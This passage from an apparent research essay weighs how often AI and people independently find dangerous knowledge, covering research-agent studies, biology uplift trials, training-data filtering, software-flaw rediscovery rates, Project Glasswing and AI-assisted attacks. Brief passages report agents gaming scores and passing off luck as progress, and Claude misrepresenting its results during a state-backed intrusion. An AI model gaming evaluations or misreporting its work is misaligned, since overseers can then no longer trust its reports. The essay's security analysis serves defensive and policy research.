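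Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon reach superintelligence through runaway self-improvement. To check whether their own software had caused the failures, they repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

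*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports better results from an agent that chose its own questions. All five of the agent's projects led to finished papers, which outside AI reviewers rated at or near conference-workshop standard. This result is hard to interpret because no human expert graded the papers, and in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected outright.

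### Ideas that are easy to check

The evidence from mathematics is very different. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

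Another case concerns a conjecture that Aaronson made with Andris Ambainis in 2011, that quantum computers have no decisive advantage on a certain class of problems with random inputs. According to 72news.ru (2026), relaying a report in *New Scientist*, David Turturean and colleagues at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used Claude Fable 5.2 to find a proof. Others improved the result twice, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Ambainis had given up hope of solving the problem himself. In a fuller account, four Stanford researchers described the proof as a new and more intricate combination of known ideas.

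These are original insights by any ordinary standard, so the claim that very few people could have had a paper's idea is weaker than it was in 2019, at least for people with access to the best models. The claim still has some force because specialists chose these problems and recognised the importance of the answers, and an outsider might not have known what to ask. The successful models are also closed, so their developers can refuse dangerous requests.

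AI research falls between a proof and an open-ended study, and the evidence there is mixed. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition model to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 improved on the record method, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly tuned its settings. Another post, *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, describes a similar contest for small language models. In that contest, a human idea called Muon cut training time by 21% in 2024, and contributors have credited AI with helping on four recent improvements. In a separate case, an AI system beat the best human versions of a piece of chip software by more than 15%. The experts who set that task said its strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better".

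Other studies find few new ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), only three of 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks (1.2%) counted as novel after human review. Most combined established techniques, and agents that departed from those techniques were more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the scoring. None of the three came from the strongest models tested. According to *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), GPT-5 tried more unusual solutions to machine-learning competitions than human medal winners, but got no better results from them. Among the humans, gold medallists had the most original solutions.

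Much of this difference probably comes from how easily and reliably somebody can check an answer. An agent can produce thousands of attempted proofs, and Lean will reject every faulty one. Epoch's task had a numerical score, but each test used hours of chip time and the score varied by chance, which let Sol and Fable 5 pass off luck as progress. Kirgis and colleagues' questions had no score, so an agent needed the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad experiment.

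If this is right, AI should raise counterfactual possession soonest for dangerous knowledge that is quick to test. A software flaw is a good candidate, since an attack program either works or doesn't. A more persuasive kind of fraud is harder to test because it has to work on people. For knowledge that takes slow, expensive experiments, insight may remain scarce for longer, and a paper reporting what worked could still save an attacker years.

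### Trials with a comparison group

Agents are only a partial substitute for human attackers. Researchers can measure how much a new source helps people by randomly assigning participants to have it or not and comparing the two groups' success rates. The source adds s1 − s0, where s1 is the success rate with the source and s0 is the rate without it. Subtracting s0 accounts for people who would have succeeded anyway. Assignment has to be random because people who choose to use a new source may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

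The measured benefit of an AI model depends on what the comparison group uses. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Some used Claude Fable 5 and the others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one. Fable 5 would probably have looked more useful against a comparison group with no AI, but that would have measured its benefit over working without AI.

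Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this design to study the serious worry that AI could help people without training do dangerous laboratory work. They had 153 novices attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and the AI models of the time, and the comparison group could use only the internet.

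In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not significantly. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

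Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. The two percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI, calculated from those counts, runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues would have needed around 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

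If only one person in 2,000 succeeded, as in the earlier example of 100,000 individuals, even a group of 320 would most likely include no one who did. Successes that rare can still matter when a very large number of people might try.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial result doesn't contradict this caution, but it makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, as the models' high scores on written tests might have suggested.

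Unlike these volunteers, a determined group can recruit someone with training, divide the work and keep going after the study would have ended. These differences could matter more than the choice of model. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because people who lack skill may keep failing and people also learn from their mistakes, and a short trial does not measure either effect.

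The evidence also doesn't cover later models. Recruiting participants, running a trial and analysing it takes months, and the models Hong and colleagues tested were already well behind the best ones when the results came out. The internet available to the comparison group also changes, so a future trial might find that AI adds little only because ordinary search results now include AI answers.

Developers partly fill this gap by asking people to estimate what would have happened without the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios. Graders thought reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.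 Such estimates are quick to collect and cover current models, but people may misjudge what they would have done without help they have just received. In the same exercise, the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were, which resembles what Epoch observed.

All of these trials measure the effect of access to AI. To measure the effect of a publication, researchers would give both groups the same AI and internet access, and give only one group the paper. They could not responsibly do this with a paper that might help people cause mass harm, and a harmless substitute might be easier or harder to use than the real paper.

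### Giving a model what it was never taught

Some developers try to limit misuse by removing hazardous text from training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In several studies, leaving out biology text related to weapons greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject. In one, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering did not work when OpenAI applied a version of it to gpt-oss, and it seems to work less well for narrow scientific topics than for whole fields.

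*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), the study whose filter took little compute, also tested what happened when a model trained on filtered data was given the missing information. The model could not answer questions about the hazardous material from memory, and it resisted extensive further training on that material. But it could answer when the researchers put relevant text in its prompt.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data therefore doesn't undo the publication of that knowledge. An attacker who has a dangerous paper can give it to the model, and an agent with a search tool may find the paper by itself. Filtering is more useful against people who don't know which paper they need, or when the relevant knowledge is scattered across hundreds of documents. It also makes withholding a paper more effective, because a model that lacks the background is less likely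 to work out the missing result. Casper and colleagues caution that models can sometimes infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and nobody yet knows how often harmless text is enough to produce a dangerous ability.

O'Brien's team tested whether a model could answer questions. Fable 5's failure with the SDPO paper suggests that this is easier than carrying out a method.

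## How often separate parties find the same software flaw

Security researchers have counted independent discoveries of software flaws far more carefully than anyone has counted those of AI methods. A maintainer who receives two reports can check whether one fix would resolve both. If so, two parties have found the same flaw, which researchers call rediscovery or a bug collision. The rediscovery rate gives a rough estimate of how often someone else would find a flaw that one party kept secret.

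### Two estimates from 2017

Even before AI tools were good at finding software flaws, governments wanted to know how often separate parties find the same one. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the software's maker. Keeping it secret is riskier if a criminal or a foreign agency is likely to find it too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report from the think tank RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. The records came from a private group that had programs for exploiting these flaws. They checked how many of the flaws had since become public through somebody else. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years, the longest period the data covered.

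In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) went through public records of flaws reported to the makers of software such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. They found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

The two samples differ in ways that could explain the gap. The group that RAND studied kept its flaws secret and had an incentive to collect ones that would stay secret. Many researchers look for flaws in Chrome and Android, partly because Google pays for reports, and many of them search the same new code at the same time. The rates also cover different periods. The 12.7% is the share of flaws with a recorded duplicate, not a yearly rate, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

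Neither method can detect people who find a flaw and say nothing. If a foreign agency had found one of the 207 flaws and kept it, Ablon and Bogart would not have counted a collision. A criminal who finds a flaw in Chrome has no reason to report it to Google. Both figures therefore measure how often a second party reveals a flaw, which is closer to counterfactual publication than to what attackers privately possess.

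A yearly rate is also easy to misuse over longer periods. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining secret flaws every year, the share found after t years would be 1 − 0.943^t. That is 56% after 14 years, well above the 40% in RAND's data. A yearly rate of about 3.6% would give 40%.

| Years | Share found at 5.7% a year | Share found at 3.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 17% |
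| 10 | 44% | 31% |
| 14 | 56% | 40% |

This is probably because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Outsiders find the easy ones early, and those that remain are harder to find. The flaws' lifetimes fit this explanation. The Intercept (2017) reports that they lasted 6.9 years on average before a patch or upgrade made them useless, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or longer. If the flaws had disappeared at a steady rate, with a quarter gone in 18 months, only 15% would have remained after ten years.

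Under Shapiro and Siegel's rule, even the low figure, a 5.7% chance that the attacker already knew of the flaw, justifies disclosure if the patch removes more than 94% of the danger. A patch could do this if it installs automatically on nearly every machine, but not if many users ignore it.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software (reprinted in Walton 2026). He said his projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who had used language models. Such reports are normally under embargo, which means that everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a patch is ready. Stanley worried that the companies running the models might train on what users typed, and that the models would then reveal one user's finding to another. He was tempted to assume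 that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. He proposed treating these flaws as "already publicly known". Clemens Lang of Red Hat added that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that different groups were sending the kernel's maintainers the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that people had reported "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once, while the invalid reports had so far all been invalid in different ways.

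ROI AI (2026), a company posting to the list from its sales address, had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. Even this small sample is informative, because if each report had an independent one-in-three chance of being a duplicate, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be under 1%. But the project may not have finished checking the reports, and ROI AI benefits if maintainers value them. The company also argued that duplicates are useful because they show maintainers which flaws to fix first.

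All of these figures are impressions from busy people, none of whom published a count. Maintainers overwhelmed by reports also have a reason to prefer a simpler process. Still, Samba's estimate of a third and the kernel's of a few days imply much more frequent rediscovery than the 5.7% a year in RAND's data, even allowing for the difference between secret flaws and reported ones.

Having more people search would by itself make it somewhat more common for separate parties to find the same flaw. Suppose each searcher has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year. With ten other searchers, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. AI tools let people search who previously couldn't, and let each person search more code. But if everyone uses the same model, the chances are not independent, and the searchers will report some flaws repeatedly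 and all miss others.

### How much the models overlap

Bachmeyer's argument assumes that language models keep finding the same things. Repeated runs of one model partly support this. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run found between 68% and 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found over two runs. In a test of five identical runs described in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), when models found a flaw on the reference list, they found it in every run 85% of the time. Only 14% of their other reports came up in every run. If many of those other reports were mistakes, this matches Bagnall's experience with Samba.

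Different models overlap much less. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 parts of the core of Windows, without giving them source code or hints about where to look. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer than the one they had searched. Only 16 of these (23%) were found by more than one model. The models often missed flaws in functions they had examined. Counting each model's discoveries separately gives a total of 110, and for 77 of these, another model had examined the same function without reporting a flaw in it.

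The 23% is probably too low as a general estimate, because the 70 flaws exclude any that someone else found and Microsoft repaired over nine months of updates. Counting repaired flaws suggests a much higher rate. Of the models' 64 discoveries in the two most serious classes, Microsoft had repaired 48, or 75%, by September 2026, presumably because someone else, at Microsoft or outside it, had found them too. That figure counts a flaw twice if two models found it. Some discoveries may also reflect published fixes in the models' training data, although Kim and colleagues calculate that this could affect at most 11% of all discoveries. An OpenAI grant supported the study, in which an OpenAI model found the most flaws and did the grading, with some human corrections.

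Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, show that some flaws are much harder to find than others. They work for AISLE, which sells AI security tools, and they tested ten small, cheap models on 95 published flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered. Each model got the relevant files and four attempts at each flaw. In one version of the test, 21 flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. The easy ones were mostly in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 that no model found were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure.

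An average rediscovery rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular flaw. Maintainers can reasonably assume that other people with AI tools will find a simple mistake in a web application within days. A subtle flaw in old C code may be found by only one lucky searcher. Maintainers could estimate which kind they have by running several cheap models on the affected file and counting how many detect the flaw.

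### What a patch or an announcement gives attackers

Bagnall also warned that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, because a patch shows which lines changed and therefore where the flaw was. He thought this made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least to protect against opportunists with little skill. ROI AI similarly objected to making reports public because doing so puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers.

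The first of two distinct proposals is to publish a flaw before a patch exists. In Shapiro and Siegel's terms, an attack would then be as likely to succeed after publication as before, so the threshold is 1. Even if there were a 90% chance that attackers already knew about the flaw, publication would add to the danger by removing the 10% chance that they didn't. Publication could help only if it led to a faster patch or if users could protect themselves in some other way, such as by switching off the affected feature.

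The other proposal is to release a fix as soon as it is ready. Under an embargo, maintainers often hold a finished patch for days or weeks so that several distributors can release it together. A high rediscovery rate is a good argument against this, because the delay gives anyone else who finds the flaw more time to attack unpatched machines. The best length for an embargo depends on how much faster users install a patch when distributors have had time to prepare. Bagnall noted that some engineers spend all their time planning upgrades to cloud systems, while their own workstations update programs automatically. He suggested that different projects may need different rules.

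### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale in April 2026, when it had to decide what to do with a model that could find thousands of flaws. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic reasoned that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. It wanted defenders to use the time before attackers had an equivalent model.

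Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch the flaws.

Patching went much more slowly. Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the programme was nearly five months old. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were listed there as fixed. The ledger may lag behind events, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings. Garrity also works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. On either figure, defenders had yet to patch most of the findings despite their head start.

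The ledger also contains a little evidence about rediscovery. Anthropic marked only two findings as duplicates, but in 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. That is about one for every 11 fixed findings, close to the 2017 rates. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody can mark a finding as a duplicate until a maintainer has seen it, and maintainers had seen fewer than one in ten. Garrity expects more rediscoveries as the unreported findings get older.

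Rivals seem to have caught up with Mythos within weeks in some respects. On 14 May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. If equivalents appeared after five weeks, most of the benefit of the 24-week exclusive period calculated in *The Oracle's Gambit* disappears.

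### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Some critics went further and argued that other models could already do what Mythos Preview did. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, tested this on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase the model. He extracted the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, explained its purpose to eight small or cheap models and asked them to look for security problems. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of eight models fully worked out a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another partly worked it out.

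Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test of two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five patched examples. Vidoc supplied the right file but let the model divide it into sections, then had a separate agent examine each one. At least one model reproduced three of the five examples, and both only partly reproduced the other two. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

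David and Gervais (2026) got much worse results in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. The two University College London researchers chose six flaws, gave three models the files containing them, and allowed each model three attempts per flaw. The models identified the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. They usually settled early on another plausible problem in the same file. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six successes. The other two models were weaker than they may appear, because the identifier David and Gervais give for "Claude Opus 4.7" belongs to a model from May 2025, and their version of Kimi K2 is also from 2025.

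The tests overlap on three flaws.

| Flaw | Fort: isolated function | Vidoc: right file | David and Gervais: right file |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 8 of 8 models | Both models, in every run | 4 of 9 attempts |
| OpenBSD | 1 of 8 models fully | Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none | 0 of 9 attempts |
| FFmpeg video decoder | Not tested | Partial results from both models | 0 of 9 attempts |

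Other models could clearly find the FreeBSD flaw, but results on the OpenBSD flaw depended heavily on the model and the procedure. Vidoc gave each agent a small section to examine, while David and Gervais gave one agent a whole file and a 15-minute limit. This difference supports part of Fort's argument, that the system around a model matters as much as the model. Fort and Vidoc both sell such systems, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

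### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The main objection to these tests is that they gave the model the right function or file. A real search begins with a whole program, which may have thousands of files, and the searcher doesn't know whether any of them contains a serious flaw. Fort accepts this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argues that a good system narrows the search before using a model to examine the code closely.

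Narrowing the search works only if the model can also recognize safe code. A reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the corrected function through seven models, which raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model classified both the vulnerable and corrected versions correctly every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which have serious flaws, and a model recognises all five. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe functions, it produces about 100 false reports, and one report in 21 is real. At the false-alarm rate in Fort's test, it produces more than 6,800 false reports, and fewer than one report in 1,000 is real. The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably much lower than in Fort's test, because a function that recently had a flaw still looks suspicious. But even a rate of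 a few percent would produce far more reports than one person could check.

Simecek and colleagues later measured this burden for AISLE's 95 flaws. The best of ten models found 65 of them, but the models produced about three to four separate reports for each flaw they found, even though they examined only files known to contain one. Some of the additional reports may have described real flaws that nobody had recorded.

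Fort's test is better evidence of what attackers could do after a disclosure than before one. Much like the models in the test, an attacker who reads a patch knows exactly which function to look at. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, which suggests that cheap tools could help almost anyone understand a flaw once its location is public. It gives much less reason to think that the same people would have found the flaw without being told where to look.

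Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence, separating finding flaws from building exploits. Epoch AI sells no security tools, so it had less at stake than most of the others. The paper combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people who had considered the two models equal had used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

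The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

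Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, was blunter in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its model is uniquely powerful. But Epoch's distinction makes his claim hard to accept, because a team with fewer false alarms to check will find more real flaws with the same staff.

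Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed some people more than others. A well-funded group with its own security experts could probably have found many of the same flaws by running public models at scale. Someone without that expertise would have had trouble telling real flaws from false alarms, and more trouble building a working exploit. A few months without the model may have mattered for these people, who are in the Goldilocks zone. Early figures show no sign of a wave of attacks on flaws found by AI. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws in the first half of the year.

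### The HAWK signature scheme

Mythos Preview also found a weakness that expert reviewers had missed in two years of looking. It was in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

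Apparently nobody else found this weakness in two years, although many capable people had the complete design and would have gained professionally from breaking it. There is no evidence that a state found it and kept quiet in the hope that the scheme would become a standard, but nobody can rule this out. It is unknown whether another laboratory's model would have found the weakness later in 2026, though any large company or government could have afforded the search.

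Publication was still an easy decision because nobody had deployed HAWK. Withdrawing it removed the whole danger, so the threshold in Shapiro and Siegel's rule was close to zero, and it hardly mattered whether attackers already knew about the flaw. If banks and governments had already been using HAWK, they might have needed years to replace it, and the low rediscovery rate would have been a strong reason to warn them privately before publishing.

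### From software flaws to research insights

Counting works for software because a program is finite and everyone can search the same one. If one team finds 40 flaws and another, working separately, finds 30, including 12 of the same ones, the second team has found 30% of the first team's flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to find, this overlap would also imply that the program had about 100 flaws. When some flaws are easier to find than others, that estimate is too low because both teams find the easy ones.

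AI research has no such list of undiscovered ideas, and it is harder to tell when two ideas are the same than when two software flaws are. A maintainer can check whether one fix would deal with both reports, but two different training methods can produce the same ability. A group that never thought of SDPO, the method that Epoch AI hid from its models, might still have invented something equally good. Counting only exact repeats would therefore overestimate how long others would have taken to gain the ability.

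Insights are also probably harder to rediscover than flaws, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued. People who search a large program can be fairly sure that it contains flaws, and companies often pay them for finding one. An AI researcher has no guarantee that a better method exists. Samba's figure of a third is therefore probably too high for most AI research over a similar period, but nobody has measured by how much.

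A software flaw can also be patched, after which it no longer matters to the machine's owner how many people rediscover it, whereas a method for imitating voices keeps working however many groups have found it. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that fraudsters already had such a method. Publishing it would reduce the expected loss only if banks and their customers responded by removing more than two-thirds of the danger.

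## What observed attackers know and use

The one-in-three chance in that example is only an illustration. Investigators sometimes find out which tools attackers used, and their reports are the most direct evidence of what attackers know. But these reports cover only detected attackers, and nearly all of them concern computer crime.

### Ways of describing an attacker

People arguing about publication usually divide wrongdoers into states, criminal groups and individuals, as the earlier population calculation did. These labels don't show how much attackers can differ in money and skill. A criminal group may have millions of dollars but nobody who can train a model, while a person working alone may have a doctorate and very little money. In a master's project about open-weight releases, Zhang instead describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels.

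| Attribute | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Builds automated systems around models | Does what experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Some specific expertise, enough to plan an approach | Complete mastery and originality |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with leaders and defined roles | 100 or more people, with knowledge that outlasts any one member |
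| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities that it can sustain |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

Choosing one level of each attribute gives 12,500 possible attackers. One of Zhang's examples is a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of expertise and patience.

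Zhang derived the levels from published research on terrorism, biosecurity and hacking. The organisational levels, for example, draw on a model of how terrorist groups are organised, which its author had applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. None of the levels comes from observed misuse of AI because, Zhang argues, existing catalogues of attacks record what people have already done, whereas a developer has to consider people who have not acted yet. However, nobody has checked whether the levels predict who could misuse a model. The taxonomy also doesn't include estimates of how many people fit each description, which a population calculation would need.

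It is still useful for thinking about counterfactual possession, because it separates using a method from inventing one. Only people at the highest technical level would be likely to invent a new AI method. People one or two levels below can alter a model's weights or build automated systems around it, so they could use the methods in many papers but probably couldn't have invented them.

Few developers describe attackers precisely. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 developers. Magic, which makes coding models, specified someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some didn't describe an attacker at all. Two companies could therefore both conclude that attackers would gain little from a release while imagining completely different ones.

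### Where attackers get their AI tools

State-backed hackers have used the same commercial AI products as everyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, mainly by running ordinary open-source hacking tools. But according to ICAEW, an accountancy body, it made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. ICAEW adds that Google had recently judged that attackers' AI tools were at the testing stage and not very successful.

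Attackers have also used open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write its commands. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments say is part of Russian military intelligence. If that is right, a major intelligence service was using a model that anyone could download.

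Criminals have relied on these models more heavily. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that somebody had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and had sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without help. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed Anthropic's first year of such reports and says AI let previously unsophisticated attackers operate at the technical level of far more capable ones.

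Some criminals advertise AI systems of their own, but these may run on existing models. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two products that criminals were selling as WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

By late 2026 attackers had much better tools. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan an attack, operate hacking software and try again when something fails. Security testers had developed these frameworks to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems. Attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised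 access to companies' closed models. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the best known of the frameworks.

The NCSC said the frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attacks mostly exploited very simple mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. Most of these attackers did not use publicly catalogued software flaws. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks have described similar attacks, in which agents scan exposed systems and test passwords.

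The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This is compatible with Mishcon de Reya's account, which uses a different baseline. A beginner gains a lot by acquiring the abilities of a typical hacker, even if the typical hacker gains only speed. The number of capable attackers can therefore rise without anybody doing anything new.

### How much original research attackers do

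In all of these cases the attackers used models and tools that somebody else had made, and none involved a new AI method. This roughly matches the NCSC's 2025 prediction that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The NCSC expected only highly capable states, with the necessary money, data and expertise, to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. The public cases don't show whether any state has built a powerful system of its own.

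Criminals have little reason to do original research while simple methods, such as logging in with a leaked password, still work. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual figures began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts. The four also include attacks on internet-facing software, which can exploit newly discovered flaws, so the 88% may include some original work.

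AI models may soon do some of this research for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated, well-defended company network with no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

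OpenAI can refuse such requests from its customers, at least when it recognises them. But if open-weight models reach the same ability within four to seven months, the lag the institute has estimated for cyber skills in general, attackers will be able to run a similar model themselves, with no provider to refuse them. The lack of original research in the 2025 and 2026 reports would then be weak evidence that attackers will do none in 2027.

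### Whether attackers take up published work

Software flaws provide the best data on how attackers respond to new public knowledge, because each flaw has a publication date and investigators record the first known attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of the year.

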